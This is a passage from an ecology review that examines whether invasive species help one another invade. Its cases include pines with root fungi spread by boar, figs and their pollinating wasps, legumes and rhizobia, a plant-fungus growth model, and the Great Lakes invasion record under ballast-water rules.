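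In *Non-native ecosystem engineer alters estuarine communities*, Heiman and Micheli also removed reefs. Non-native worms and amphipods colonized the newly exposed mud, which suggests that the reefs were not all that sustained the non-native species. One of the amphipods, *Monocorophium insidiosum*, was also common on the reefs, so it can evidently live without them. But removing a reef is a disturbance that may temporarily favor fast colonizers, so researchers would need to monitor the mud for longer to see whether the invaders stayed. Heiman and Micheli called reef removal a questionable way to control the invasion.

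### When native species benefit too

Ecosystem engineers also help native species. Critics of the meltdown hypothesis say the Great Lakes mussels help native and non-native species about equally often. If so, the idea that invaders favor one another may add little to the general rule that engineers change which species can live in a place.

Ricciardi and Simberloff reply that any engineer will help some native species, and that this matters only if those natives then hold back further invaders. They are right that invaders can accumulate while natives also benefit. A new reef that allows five more non-native species to establish adds five invaders to the estuary, however many native animals also live on it. But their reply does not show that invaders benefit more than natives, and critics are right to ask for that comparison.

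A fair comparison would count native and non-native animals with and without the engineer. Suppose a mudflat has 40 native animals and 10 non-native ones in each square meter. If a reef doubles both groups, the non-native share remains 20%, so the reef helps animals in general. If the reef triples the non-native animals and leaves the natives unchanged, the non-native share rises to 43%, so the reef favors invaders. Researchers would also need to study native engineers, because a reef built by a native species might favor invaders just as much.

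By this standard, the evidence for the tubeworm reefs is good, because researchers compared them with native oyster reefs and found that they mainly favored non-native species. *Falcataria* also helped invaders more than natives, since guava increased while the native ʻōhiʻa declined. The evidence from the dead firetrees is mixed, because native and introduced plants increased by similar amounts.

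Comparing invaders with native species can mislead if few of the natives are in a position to benefit. González-Bernal, Greenlees and colleagues (2012), in *Cane Toads on Cowpats*, studied invasive toads on a cattle farm in northern Australia. They found 17 of 26 toads sitting on cow dung, which covered 0.4% of the ground. In enclosures, toads with access to dung ate more because it attracted dung beetles. The researchers had never seen native frogs use dung this way. But few native frogs live on such disturbed land, and many of those that do are tree frogs that spend little time on the ground. The absence of native frogs from the dung is therefore weak evidence about whether cattle favor invaders over native species in general.

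A further experiment could test whether natives helped by the engineer resist newcomers. Researchers would remove these natives from one of two sets of plots, leave the engineer in both, and then introduce the same non-native species to each. If the newcomers did much worse where the natives remained, the engineer would be slowing invasion by helping natives. If they did equally well in both sets, Ricciardi and Simberloff's reply would hold.

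### How much of an eleven-species chain is known

Buckthorn is central to one of the longest proposed chains of invaders. In *Soybean aphid as part of a potential four-species invasional meltdown* (2008), Heimpel, Frelich and colleagues proposed a chain of four species, including earthworms, buckthorn and the soybean aphid. By 2010, they had extended it to eleven. Ricciardi and Simberloff's account shows that some links are much more certain than others.

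| Helper | Species helped | Proposed help | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| European nightcrawler, an earthworm | Buckthorn | Each promotes the other | Reported as a mutualism |
| European starling | Buckthorn | Spreads its seeds | Possible |
| Buckthorn | Oat crown rust and soybean aphid | Serves as a host plant | Reported directly |
| Soybean aphid | Two beetles and a parasitic wasp | Provides food | Feeding reported, regional increase assumed |
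| European nightcrawler | An Asian flatworm | Provides prey | Likely |

The link between buckthorn and the aphid is among the strongest. Buckthorn is the aphid's main winter host, and the aphid spread to 24 US states within about seven years of its discovery in North America in 2000. The link from the aphid to its predators is weaker. A beetle that eats aphids might become more numerous because of them, or it might eat fewer of its other prey. Researchers would have to follow beetle numbers across a region to tell which is happening.

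Uncertainty grows along the chain, and the help may also get weaker, so the first species could have very little effect on the last even if every link is real. Suppose that earthworms account for a third of the buckthorn in a region, buckthorn for half of the aphids, and aphids for a fifth of the beetles. If each effect passes on in proportion, earthworms account for only one beetle in thirty.

The entomologist David Ragsdale told AgWeb that nobody knew which part of the chain was most critical, but that the aphid needed all of it to exist in the United States. The evidence listed here does not establish that the aphid needs the whole chain. Its need for a winter host is well supported, but earthworms would be essential only if too little buckthorn could grow without them to sustain the aphid.

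Ohio State University described a later project that called buckthorn a "keystone invader" and studied it across four Midwestern states. Researchers could test whether the name fits by removing buckthorn from some farming districts and comparing them with similar districts where it remained. If aphids declined but their predators did not, buckthorn would still matter to the aphids, but its effect would not extend to the predators.

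## Introduced partners that plants need before they can invade

Some introduced plants cannot reproduce, or even survive as seedlings, without a particular kind of partner. If the partner is missing, people can grow the plant for decades without it spreading. Once the partner arrives, a street tree or a plantation can become the source of an invasion. The best-studied cases are pines and their root fungi, figs and their pollinating wasps, and legumes and the bacteria that supply them with nitrogen.

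A plant's dependence on its partner is obligate if the plant fails without it. Anything less, from slight to almost complete dependence, is facultative. A plant may also need its partner at only one stage of life. A planted fig tree grows well without its wasp but sets no seed. A pine seed sprouts without fungi, but the seedling is likely to die within a few years unless fungi colonize its roots.

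### Pines and root fungi

Pines are native almost entirely to the Northern Hemisphere. They live with ectomycorrhizal fungi, which coat the tips of their roots and supply nutrients in exchange for sugar. Foresters learned how much pines need these fungi when early plantings outside the trees' native range failed. *A single ectomycorrhizal fungal species can enable a Pinus invasion* (Hayward, Horton and colleagues, 2015) reports that pines without the fungi rarely survive beyond a year or two unless people water and fertilize them. Foresters often solved the problem by bringing in soil or forest litter that contained the fungi, which made plantations possible and, in some regions, invasions as well.

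A planting can fail for other reasons, such as drought, so better evidence comes from Isla Victoria, an island 20 kilometers long in a lake in Argentine Patagonia. People planted about 135 species of non-native trees there between 1910 and the late 1930s. According to *Biotic resistance by seed predators could halt plant invasions* (Nuñez, Simberloff and Relva, 2007), these included 43 pine species and 60% of the world's known invasive species in the pine family. Yet only a few species have invaded, and they are dense only near the plantations.

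Nuñez, Horton and Simberloff (2008), in *Lack of mutualisms as barrier for Pinaceae invasion*, grew seedlings in soil collected far from plantations, with and without added fungi. The seedlings with added fungi grew three times as much. Without added fungi, soil from near the plantations produced four times as many seedlings colonized by fungi as soil from farther away, and five times as many fungal species. Field experiments gave similar results.

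Because seedlings with and without added fungi grew in the same soil, differences between sites cannot explain the threefold gap. But the experiment measured seedling growth, not population spread, so it cannot show how much faster the pines would have invaded with more fungi.

Introduced pines may need only one suitable fungus to invade. Hayward and colleagues sampled the roots of 104 lodgepole pines in and around a plantation near Coyhaique, in Chilean Patagonia, and obtained usable DNA from 71. They found only four species of fungus, whereas forests in the pines' native range can contain several hundred. Most trees more than 250 meters from the plantation had just one, *Suillus luteus*. The team took only about 20 centimeters of fine root from each tree, so some trees may have had other fungi elsewhere, but the pines evidently need very few fungal species to invade. As far as the team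 knew, nobody had brought fungi to the area on purpose.

### How boar and deer spread the fungi

Pine seeds and fungal spores travel separately, so a seed can land where there are no fungi. In *Exotic Mammals Disperse Exotic Fungi That Promote Invasion by Exotic Trees* (2013), Nuñez, Hayward and colleagues tested whether introduced mammals on Isla Victoria carry the spores. They collected droppings from deer and wild boar in native forest within 200 meters of the plantations and sanded off the outer millimeter to remove contamination. They then planted ponderosa pine and Douglas-fir in 160 pots of sterilized soil mixed with ground droppings, and in 40 more pots with sterilized droppings.

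After nine months, fungi had colonized about 35% of the seedlings grown with boar droppings, 16% of those grown with deer droppings, and none of those grown with sterilized droppings. All seven fungal species that the team identified were non-native. About 70% of the identified fungi belonged to *Rhizopogon*, which attracts mammals by its smell. It fruits underground, so wind probably carries few of its spores. Native rodents are unlikely to be the main carriers, since three trapping campaigns near the plantations caught only one mouse.

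The experiment shows that droppings contain living spores, but not that boar have helped pines grow farther from the plantations. Boar reached the island only in 1999, but the researchers expect them to extend the invasion because boar elsewhere travel 1 to 12 kilometers a day. To test this, researchers could sow pine seeds at several distances from the plantations, fence boar out of half the plots, and follow the seedlings for some years.

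Nuñez and colleagues call the case an invasional meltdown, and it fits the definition that requires help among three or more invaders. The boar eat the fungi and spread their spores, the fungi sustain the pines, and the pines feed the fungi. Nobody has shown that the fungi increase the number of boar, or that these interactions have made invasions accelerate.

### Figs and their wasps

A fig is a hollow structure lined with tiny flowers. A female wasp crawls inside, pollinates some of the flowers and lays her eggs in others. Most fig species rely on one or a few wasp species, and the wasp larvae can develop only inside figs. The tree and the wasp therefore need each other to reproduce, and the tree has to arrive first.

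Nadel, Frank and Knight report in *Escapees and Accomplices* that people had introduced more than 60 non-native fig species into southern Florida as ornamentals. Three became weeds because their pollinating wasps also arrived. One was *Ficus microcarpa*, a street tree from Asia and Australasia that is planted throughout the warmer parts of the world. According to Ramirez, its wasp was one of two foreign fig pollinators that Stange and Knight reported in 1987 as recently established in Florida. Once the wasp had arrived, the tree could set seed and spread beyond where people had planted it.

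The timing in Florida could be a coincidence, but the same tree has a similar history elsewhere. In Hawaii, people released the wasp in the 1930s to help propagate the tree for reforestation. Birds then carried the tree's seeds through the islands, and it became a troublesome weed. In South Africa, people have planted the tree widely, but van Noort, Wang and Compton (2013), in *Fig Wasps*, did not find its usual pollinator there and concluded that the tree could not reproduce.

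Studies in the 1930s suggested that a related species, the India rubber tree (*Ficus elastica*), had lost its pollinator and died out in the wild. Harrison, Chong and colleagues (2017) report in *Pollination of Ficus elastica* that wild seedlings began to appear in Singapore around 2005, and they identified the wasp that was pollinating the trees.

A fig does not always invade once its wasp arrives. The sacred fig, *Ficus religiosa*, has had its wasp in southern Africa for at least 22 years, according to van Noort and colleagues. The tree reproduces there but had not spread into new areas by 2013, probably because much of the region lacks the monsoon climate of its native range.

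### Legumes and nitrogen-fixing bacteria

Most plants in the legume family, which includes peas, clovers and acacias, get nitrogen from bacteria called rhizobia, which live in swellings on their roots. Each seedling has to pick up the bacteria from the soil. The partnership could help a legume invade poor soil, or hold it back where suitable bacteria are missing.

In *Symbiosis limits establishment of legumes outside their native range* (2017), Simonsen, Dinnage and colleagues compared 3,213 legume species that have this partnership with 317 that do not. On average, the species with the partnership had established in 49.7% fewer regions outside their native range. Among species that had established in at least one new region, the difference was 37.1%.

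These data list the places where species established, but not the introductions that failed. People might simply have carried the partnered species to fewer places. The researchers therefore used each plant's number of human uses as a rough measure of how often people had moved it. After this adjustment, the partnered legumes had still established in fewer places among species with no recorded uses. The gap narrowed as the number of uses rose and eventually reversed among highly useful species, perhaps because farmers and foresters supplied the bacteria.

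That reversal supports the explanation that missing bacteria hold legumes back, but the study did not measure bacteria in the soil. The pattern could also arise if conditions were unsuitable for fixing nitrogen, or if feeding the bacteria left legumes with less for their own growth. Against the second possibility, Simonsen and colleagues point to experiments in which invasive nitrogen-fixing plants outgrew other invasive plants in fertile soil.

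### How dependence changes a plant's growth

The legume results seem to conflict with work by Moyano and colleagues, who found that highly invasive tree species depend more on their fungi than other trees do. A model from Narayanan, Lutz and Shaw (2025), in *Coexistence of coinvading species with mutualism and competition*, suggests how both findings could be right. For a single plant species without competitors, its growth equation is

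dF/dt = F[(1 − δ)r + δαP/(h + P) − dF].

F is the density of the plant, P is the density of the fungus, and dF/dt is how fast the plant's density changes. The plant's dependence on the fungus, δ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The plant's own growth rate is r, and α is the most the fungus can add. When P equals h, the plant gets half of that maximum. The d inside the brackets measures how strongly plants of the same species crowd one another.

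The first term is growth without help, which shrinks as dependence rises. The second is growth from the partnership, which increases with dependence and levels off as the fungus becomes abundant. The plant's density stops changing when the two together equal the crowding term, so its equilibrium is

F = [(1 − δ)r + δαP/(h + P)]/d.

Narayanan and colleagues set r at 0.3, α at 0.5, h at 0.3 and d at 0.1. The fungus alone would settle at a density of 3. The fraction P/(h + P) is then 3/3.3, or about 0.91, so the growth rate available from the fungus is about 0.45. For a plant with δ = 0.9, the equilibrium is (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.45)/0.1, or about 4.4, compared with only 0.3 without the fungus.

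| Dependence (δ) | Density without fungus | Density with fungus at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 |

The simulations used the first two values of δ. Both describe facultative dependence, meaning the plant can persist alone, though at 0.9 it barely does. The partner is strictly necessary only when δ is 1. In a field survey, a plant at 0.3 might look much like one that cannot establish at all.

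The equation also shows that dependence is an advantage only when P is above 0.45. At that value, the fungus provides exactly as much growth as the plant gives up, so the two plants reach the same density. Below it, the less dependent plant does better. Invasive trees may tend to be highly dependent because foresters brought the fungi with them, while most legumes arrived in places with too few bacteria. This explanation is speculative, since the threshold comes from chosen numbers rather than measurements of any real plant.

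The full model adds competition and lets two plant species and their shared fungus spread along a line. Without the fungus, the less dependent plant always drove out the more dependent one. With the fungus, the two could sometimes occupy different parts of the range even when they could not coexist in the same place. In some runs, the less dependent plant took over the center of the range, while the more dependent one survived by spreading faster at the edges.

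When competition was moderate or strong, the outcome depended on how far the fungus dispersed. A slow fungus lagged behind the plants, and the more dependent plant died out. A slightly faster fungus was enough to make that plant win instead. Narayanan and colleagues therefore advise managers who cannot control both plants to target the more dependent one where the fungus is widespread or spreads quickly, and the less dependent one where the fungus spreads slowly.

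The model's fungus grows well without plants, but the ectomycorrhizal fungi that pines need get most of their sugar from living roots. Where there are no suitable host trees, these fungi may persist only as spores. The model also assumes uniform ground, so it cannot represent the patches of fungi around old plantations.

### When local partners are good enough

A plant needs an introduced partner only if nothing already present can do the same job. For *Ficus microcarpa*, native wasps are a poor substitute for its own pollinator. Van Noort and colleagues found two African pollinator species breeding in its figs in South Africa, but a total of only six females. By comparison, they found hundreds of some introduced wasps that live in the figs without pollinating them. The African wasps might produce a few seeds, but hardly enough for an invasion.

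Legumes have more possible partners. *Invasive legumes can associate with many mutualists of native legumes* reports that the invaders can use bacteria (rhizobia) from native legumes but usually do not. Ricciardi and Simberloff also describe hybrids of native and non-native rhizobia that can live in soil where purely non-native ones cannot, which lets the introduced legumes spread farther.

Pines are usually incompatible with the native fungi of the places they invade, but suitable introduced fungi have become common. Richardson and colleagues suggested in 1994 that these fungi were already so widespread in the Southern Hemisphere that a lack of them was unlikely to stop pines from invading. Policelli (2020) found suitable fungi even in Patagonian soil that pines had not invaded. Douglas-fir may be more restricted, because plantings on New Zealand's South Island have failed for lack of the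 right fungi. A lack of suitable fungi may therefore limit invasion on Isla Victoria only temporarily, and results from one species or decade may not apply to another.

Some trees use several kinds of partner at once. *Context dependency, co-introductions, novel mutualisms, and host shifts* (Santolamazza-Carbone, Durán-Otero and Calviño-Cancela, 2019) reports that eucalyptus in northwestern Spain associates both with fungi that came with it from Australia and with fungi it acquired in Spain. Nearby trees can also affect which fungi an invader encounters, according to *Mycorrhizal co-invasion and novel interactions depend on neighborhood context*, a New Zealand study by Moeller, Dickie and colleagues. Finding an introduced fungus on an invader's roots is therefore not enough to show that the invader needed it.

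### A missing partner or too few seeds

Few seeds travel far from a plantation. Suppose 1,000 pine seeds land each year on a hectare beside the trees and 10 land on a hectare a kilometer away. If one seed in 20 becomes a tree in each place, the near hectare gains 50 trees a year and the far one gains one every two years. The invasion would stay close to the plantation even if the right fungi were everywhere.

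Researchers could separate these explanations by sowing equal numbers of seeds in both places and adding fungi to half of the plots. If the distant seedlings thrived without added fungi, a shortage of seeds had kept the pines away, but if they thrived only with the fungi, the partner had been missing. Foresters in New Zealand ran part of this test when they sowed seed of three introduced pines with *Rhizopogon* spores. The New Zealand Farm Forestry Association's *Mighty mycorrhizae* reports that the spores improved early survival and made the seedlings larger, though the size advantage was sometimes brief.

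If the sown seeds failed either way, something else was responsible, which on Isla Victoria could be animals that eat seeds. *Multiple hypotheses explain Pinaceae invasion on Isla Victoria, Argentina* found that intense seed predation and the lack of fungi may be holding the trees back, while browsing by introduced deer seems to help them. The number of seeds appeared to matter less. Covering half of the plots with wire cages would show how much the seed eaters matter and whether adding fungi makes a difference once the seeds are protected.

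For figs, the two explanations are the same, because the trees produce no seeds when their wasp is missing. Researchers can check for seeds by cutting open ripe figs.

### Why the partner is a point of control

An introduced tree cannot invade until its obligate partner arrives, but people may keep planting it in the meantime. By the time the partner arrives, mature trees may be growing across a whole region, so the invasion can begin in many places at once. The species can therefore look harmless during the period when removing it would cost least.

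It also gives managers a second target. South Africa could keep *Ficus microcarpa* from spreading by keeping out its pollinating wasp, without felling every street tree. That will be difficult, because the wasps can travel inside imported figs and the wind can carry some fig wasps tens or even hundreds of kilometers. Van Noort and colleagues expected the pollinator to arrive soon. For places where it has already arrived, Nadel and colleagues suggest studying whether other fig insects that harm pollinating wasps could help control weedy figs.

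Fungi are harder to remove than wasps because *Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* spores can survive in the soil for years, so they can remain after the pines are felled. Dickie, St John and colleagues (2013) found in *Belowground legacies of Pinus contorta invasion and removal* that both the invasion of lodgepole pine and its removal increased the supply of these fungi in the soil, and that Douglas-fir then established more easily.

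This shared use of fungi comes closer to the strong claim of meltdown than the fig and wasp do, because a fungus can help several kinds of tree invade, while a specialized wasp usually helps only one. On Isla Victoria, two of the fungi in the droppings colonized both ponderosa pine and Douglas-fir. Each new pine species could then increase the supply of fungi for the next. That would count as acceleration only if the share of introduced pine species that establish kept rising as the fungi spread.

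## Does facilitation make invasions accelerate? The Great Lakes

To test whether invasions accelerate, researchers need a long record from one place where many invaders live together, and the Great Lakes of North America provide one. *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*, an article in The Conversation by the biologist Anthony Ricciardi, reports that nearly 190 non-native species have established in the lakes' basin over the past two centuries. From 1959 to 2006, biologists found a new one every six to seven months on average, a higher rate than in any other freshwater system.

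Two of these species, the zebra mussel and the quagga mussel, are central to the argument about meltdown. Biologists first recorded them in North America in 1986 and 1988. Both are ecosystem engineers. Their beds provide food and shelter for small animals, and they filter the water so thoroughly that plants can grow deeper.

### The record and the tally

In *Facilitative interactions among aquatic invaders* (2001), Ricciardi asked whether meltdown or biotic resistance better explained the history of invasions in the Great Lakes. He counted 162 established non-native species, of which biologists recorded 40 in the first half of the twentieth century and 76 in the second. An upward-bending curve fitted the running total better than a straight line, though it explained only 4% more of the variation.

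The number of new species recorded each decade rose around the middle of the century and then stayed almost level for five decades. Biologists recorded 15 in the 1960s, 17 in the 1970s and 15 in each of the next two decades, which leaves about 14 for the 1950s. If invasions were making further invasions more likely, the rate should have kept rising, although any effect of the mussels might have taken longer to show.

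Ricciardi also searched the literature for direct interactions between pairs of invaders in the lakes, and found 101.

| Effect on the two species | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain (+/+) | 3 | Zebra mussel and Eurasian watermilfoil, a water plant |
| One gains, the other is unaffected (+/0) | 14 | A small crustacean living among zebra mussels |
| One gains at the other's expense (+/−) | 73 | Round goby eating zebra mussels |
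| One loses, the other is unaffected (−/0) | 4 | Common carp spoiling the habitat of curly pondweed |
| Both lose (−/−) | 7 | Zebra and quagga mussels competing |

Purely positive interactions outnumber purely negative ones by 17 to 11, as meltdown requires. But the overall balance depends on the 73 cases of exploitation, in which one species gains and the other loses. With these included, 90 of the 101 pairs have a species that gains and 84 have one that loses. Ricciardi argued that many of the losers, like the zebra mussels that gobies eat, hardly suffer. In 25 of the 73 cases, a newcomer exploited an invader that had arrived before it.

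The tally covers fewer than 1% of the 13,041 possible pairs among 162 species, and researchers probably studied the pairs where they expected an effect. It also includes a crustacean, *Gammarus fasciatus*, that is not on the US government's list of non-native species in the lakes. Without that species, the tally is 15 to 10.

### Species that meet again

The mussels and many of the lakes' other recent invaders come from the Ponto-Caspian region, the basins of the Black and Caspian Seas. Ricciardi and Simberloff call the idea that these species help one another "coevolved species assembly". Species that evolved together have adapted to one another, so they may compete less, and predators and parasites may quickly find the prey and hosts they are used to. If ships keep bringing species from one region, they may gradually rebuild that region's food web somewhere else.

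Part of that web now exists in the Great Lakes. Mussel beds gave food and shelter to *Echinogammarus ischnus*, a Ponto-Caspian amphipod, and its biomass in Lake Erie rose twentyfold. In their home waters, young round gobies eat mainly such amphipods, while adults prefer mussels. *Cordylophora caspia*, a relative of jellyfish that grows in colonies, eats mussel larvae and attaches to mussel shells. It had been inconspicuous in the Great Lakes for decades before biologists saw it growing thickly on mussel beds in Lake Michigan.

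These links are plausible, but they may not depend on shared history. Some invaders with no common past also help one another, such as an Asian bryozoan that grows on Eurasian water plants. Braga and colleagues found weaker support for meltdown among species with shared origins. Ricciardi and Simberloff, however, cite a simulation in which introducing species with a shared history accelerated invasion. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that such a group would settle into a more stable community, which might resist newcomers.

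Shipping also explains much of the arrival of Ponto-Caspian species. Ships carried water from that region to the lakes in their ballast tanks, which they fill to stay stable when they have little cargo. From 1993, rules required ships to replace freshwater ballast with seawater on the way. This favored species that tolerate a wide range of salinity, as many Ponto-Caspian species do. Ricciardi and Simberloff accept that these species arrived largely because of their traits and the traffic between the regions, but think they then spread and became dominant so quickly because they helped one another.

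### Three objections and the replies

Ten years after Ricciardi's paper, DeVanna, Bodamer and colleagues (2011) argued in *An alternative hypothesis to invasional meltdown in the Laurentian Great Lakes region* that the apparent meltdown was due to one unusually influential kind of animal, zebra and quagga mussels. These mussels took part in all three of Ricciardi's mutualisms and eight of his 14 commensalisms.

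Ricciardi and Simberloff reply that the original definition allows one invader to provide most of the help, so they now include keystone facilitators. They are right about the definition, but a single helper may raise the invasion rate only once. The objection still matters if the species it helped do not help others.

DeVanna and colleagues also objected that the mussels help native species about as often as they help invaders. They used 15 studies that measured populations of bottom-living invertebrates or water plants with and without live mussels. They divided a species' score between the outcomes when studies of it disagreed.

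| Response of invertebrates to mussels | 101 native species | 7 non-native species |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 33% | 58% |
| No significant change | 53% | 28% |
| Decreased | 14% | 14% |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with only seven non-native species, the test could have missed a large difference. Reclassifying one species can change the non-native percentages by 14 points. The faucet snail, for example, counts as unaffected in this table, yet Ricciardi reported that it had tripled in the St. Lawrence River where mussels became dense.

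The table also leaves out the native mussels of the family Unionidae, because no study of them met the team's criteria. Glon (2017) lists these mussels and open-water fish among the natives that zebra and quagga mussels harm, while some bottom-living invaders benefit. When DeVanna and colleagues added 40 native mussel species as harmed, the overall result did not change. But with those species included, the share of native species that increased would fall to about 24%, and the share that decreased would rise to 39%. The data do not show that zebra and quagga mussels help native and invasive species equally, and they give some reason to think that invaders benefit more.

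The most serious objection was that the species the mussels helped did not go on to help further invaders. DeVanna and colleagues found only one possible case in which this happened. Mussels probably helped the round goby, and the goby may have helped two non-native parasites to invade, but a later survey did not find one of the two parasites on gobies in the lakes.

Ricciardi and Simberloff answer with an older chain that does not involve mussels. The sea lamprey, which feeds on the blood and body fluids of other fish, contributed to a collapse of lake trout, the native top predator. With fewer predators, the alewife, a small non-native fish, became established and multiplied. Alewives then became the main food of Chinook salmon in Lake Michigan and helped that non-native predator persist. Ricciardi had suggested in 2001 that the salmon might in turn have helped two non-native water fleas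 by eating so many small fish.

This chain may show invaders helping other species in several tiers, but some links are weaker than others. According to USGS's *Invasive species control and management* (2022), the lamprey worsened declines that overfishing had caused, so it was only partly responsible for the loss of the alewife's predators. Fishery agencies stocked the salmon on purpose, so the alewife sustained them but did not open the lakes to them. The benefit to the water fleas is conjecture. Even if every link holds, one chain cannot show that the lakes became steadily easier to invade.

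A species can help another to establish only if it arrives first, so DeVanna and colleagues checked which species biologists had recorded first in 68 of Ricciardi's pairs. It was the helper in 36 pairs and the beneficiary in 32, roughly what chance would produce. Some pairs may be in the wrong order, because biologists don't always find species in the order they arrived. But Ricciardi and Simberloff concede that the lakes offer few clear cases of an invader that could not have established without help. They point instead to ample evidence of help after establishment, although such help does not add to the number of invaders.

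### Why a rising curve proves little

The record of invasions cannot settle the matter either, because facilitation and growing colonization pressure can produce the same rising record, as the earlier island example showed. The table shows four versions of that example over a century, set in a lake. Each version starts with ten non-native species arriving a year, each with a 5% chance of establishing. Where established species help or hinder later ones, each established species raises or lowers that chance by 0.1 percentage point.

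If we treat growth as continuous, help from established species and a 1% yearly rise in arrivals give the same total throughout the century, 50 × (e^(0.01t) − 1) after t years, where e is about 2.718.

| What happens | Arrivals per year at the end | Chance of establishing at the end | Total after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 5% | 50 |
| Each species helps later ones | 10 | 13.6% | 86 |
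| Each species hinders later ones | 10 | 1.8% | 32 |
| Arrivals grow by 1% a year | 27 | 5% | 86 |

Only the middle columns separate facilitation from growing traffic, and filling them in requires a count of the species that arrived but failed to establish themselves, which nobody has for the Great Lakes. Ricciardi used cargo ship tonnage as a substitute and found that it explained 62% of the variation in the number of invaders per decade. The substitute is rough because the figures include domestic ships as well as foreign ones.

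Shipping explained less of the variation, 43%, when Ricciardi counted only species that ships had probably carried. If shipping alone drove invasions, the relationship should have been stronger for those species. He suggested that facilitation might explain the weaker relationship, since it would help invaders whatever route they took. But he also noted that shipping had grown while trade was linking the lakes to more regions, and concluded that it was impossible to separate facilitation clearly from the growing number of introductions.

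Searching harder can also increase the number of species discovered, even if the rate of invasion stays the same. Suppose that five species establish every decade and that biologists find a fifth of the undetected ones each decade. They find one species in the first decade, 1.8 on average in the second and about 4.5 in the tenth, because undetected species accumulate. If they then search harder and find two-fifths, they discover about nine in the eleventh decade.

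DeVanna and colleagues thought that more introductions or better detection were more likely than facilitation to have caused the rise in invasions in the Great Lakes. Ricciardi had already addressed detection, noting that biologists did much of the survey work on the lakes' species several decades ago. His argument is stronger for fish and large mollusks than for the microscopic parasites among his later records, which people would find only by examining their hosts closely.

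### Closing the ballast-water route

A change in shipping rules was a better test than the curve. The 1993 requirement to exchange ballast water did not apply to ships that declared no pumpable ballast on board, which were most of the ships entering the lakes. Their tanks still held an average of 47 tonnes of leftover water and 15 tonnes of sediment, with live invertebrates in both. After unloading cargo, the ships took on lake water, which mixed with the leftovers, and then discharged the mixture at another port. Holeck, Mills and colleagues (2004) reported in *Bridging Troubled Waters* that the apparent invasion rate had risen after the exchange rules began.

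In 2006, Canada began requiring ships from overseas to flush even nearly empty tanks with seawater. The United States did the same in 2008, and inspectors checked every ship. In 2022, Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac compared the number of newly detected species in three 13-year periods.

| Period | Ballast-water rules | New invaders found |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | None for most of the period | 19 |
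| 1994–2006 | Exchange, with the gap | 26 |
| 2007–2019 | Exchange and flushing | 4 |

The count fell by 85% between the last two periods. The Conversation reports that changes in water temperature, search effort and ship traffic could not explain any of the drop. Public education and bans on owning or selling some species may have contributed. McGill University, where Ricciardi works, says the invasion rate is now at its lowest in two centuries.

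This is strong evidence that the supply of species from ships controlled how many invaders established. The mussels and other supposed helpers were still in the lakes, but they could not keep invasions going once few new species were arriving. In 2001, Ricciardi wrote that further Ponto-Caspian invasions were likely because the controls at the time did not work, and cited a list of 17 probable invaders from the region. At most four of them arrived between 2007 and 2019.

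The drop does not rule out facilitation, because the number of new invaders is the number of arrivals multiplied by their chance of success. Suppose 260 species arrived in the second period and 26 became established, a success rate of 10%. Four successes in the third period would mean the rate was unchanged if 40 species arrived, but had doubled if only 20 did. The real numbers of arrivals are unknown.

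Species also reach the lakes as aquarium pets, live bait and garden plants, which the ballast rules did not affect. If the lakes had been getting easier to invade, more species should have established by these routes. Ships account for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the invaders of recent decades, depending on the period. If the same shares apply to 1994–2006, between six and nine of that period's 26 invaders came by other routes. In the next 13 years, biologists found only four new invaders from all routes combined. The numbers are small, and the bans may have reduced this traffic too, but invasions by these routes show no sign of accelerating.

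Ricciardi and Simberloff now take a similar view of the number of invaders. They write that changes in transport explain which species invaded and, to a large extent, how fast. They claim only that meltdown plausibly contributed to the rapid spread and growth of many non-native species after they arrived. This claim is weaker than the one Ricciardi tentatively supported in 2001, and it fits the evidence better.

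### Ponto-Caspian invaders in Europe

Canals and ships have also spread Ponto-Caspian species through western Europe. In 2015, Gallardo and Aldridge asked whether Great Britain was heading for a Ponto-Caspian meltdown. Ricciardi and Simberloff cite their work as evidence that invaders help one another at least as often as they do harm, and that most of this help is useful but not essential. More of these species arriving in Britain would not confirm a meltdown unless they established more often in waters that already contained their supposed helpers.

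European researchers have tested some of the individual links. *Zebra mussel beds* describes laboratory trials in Poland in which two invasive goby species hunted midge larvae hidden in sand, among stones or in a mussel bed. Mussels protect the larvae, so a mussel bed is a poorer hunting ground than sand or stones with the same number of larvae. The bed became the better hunting ground when it held at least twice as many larvae as the sand or stones.

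Mussel beds often contain that many larvae. In seven of the eight field experiments the researchers reviewed, midge larvae were at least about twice as abundant among mussels as elsewhere. The same was true in only four of nine comparisons of lakes before and after the mussels came. The mussels can therefore help these gobies feed, but a one-hour feeding experiment in a tank does not show that mussels help gobies establish populations.

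Another laboratory study, *Synergistic impacts by an invasive amphipod and an invasive fish* (Beggel, Brandner and colleagues, 2016), measured the joint effect of two invaders on a native species. In the upper Danube, the native amphipod *Gammarus pulex* disappeared after the killer shrimp (a Ponto-Caspian amphipod) and the round goby arrived. The researchers put one goby in a tank with 40 amphipods for three hours. In tanks with pebbles for shelter, gobies ate 8.6% of the native amphipods when there were no killer shrimp and 27.3% when killer shrimp made up half of the amphipods. The killer shrimp may drive the natives out of hiding.

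Without a goby, only about 1% of the native amphipods in the mixed tanks died, so the joint effect was greater than the sum of the separate ones. But the mixed tanks held 20 native amphipods instead of 40, so although the share eaten roughly tripled, the number eaten rose by only 60%, from about 3.4 to 5.5. Tanks with 20 natives and no killer shrimp would show how much of the higher risk to each native came from having fewer natives in the tank.

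Kestrup and Ricciardi (2009) proposed a similar idea in North America, that gobies help *Echinogammarus* to replace *Gammarus fasciatus* on mussel beds. But they found in experiments that gobies ate both amphipods equally readily, and concluded that the fish had not influenced the replacement in the St. Lawrence River. Beggel and colleagues object that the gobies in those trials were too small to feed mainly on adult amphipods. The disagreement shows that a reported synergy can depend heavily on the size of the animals tested.

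*Mutual Facilitation Among Invading Nuttall's Waterweed and Quagga Mussels* (Wegner, Kronsbein and colleagues, 2019) covers a longer period in the Müggelsee, Berlin's largest lake. It follows two invaders with no shared history, Nuttall's waterweed from North America and the quagga mussel from the Ponto-Caspian region, from their arrival around 2011 and 2012. By 2017 the waterweed was the lake's most abundant underwater plant, and mussels covered a third of the lake bed. The team estimated that the mussels could filter the whole lake almost twice a day.

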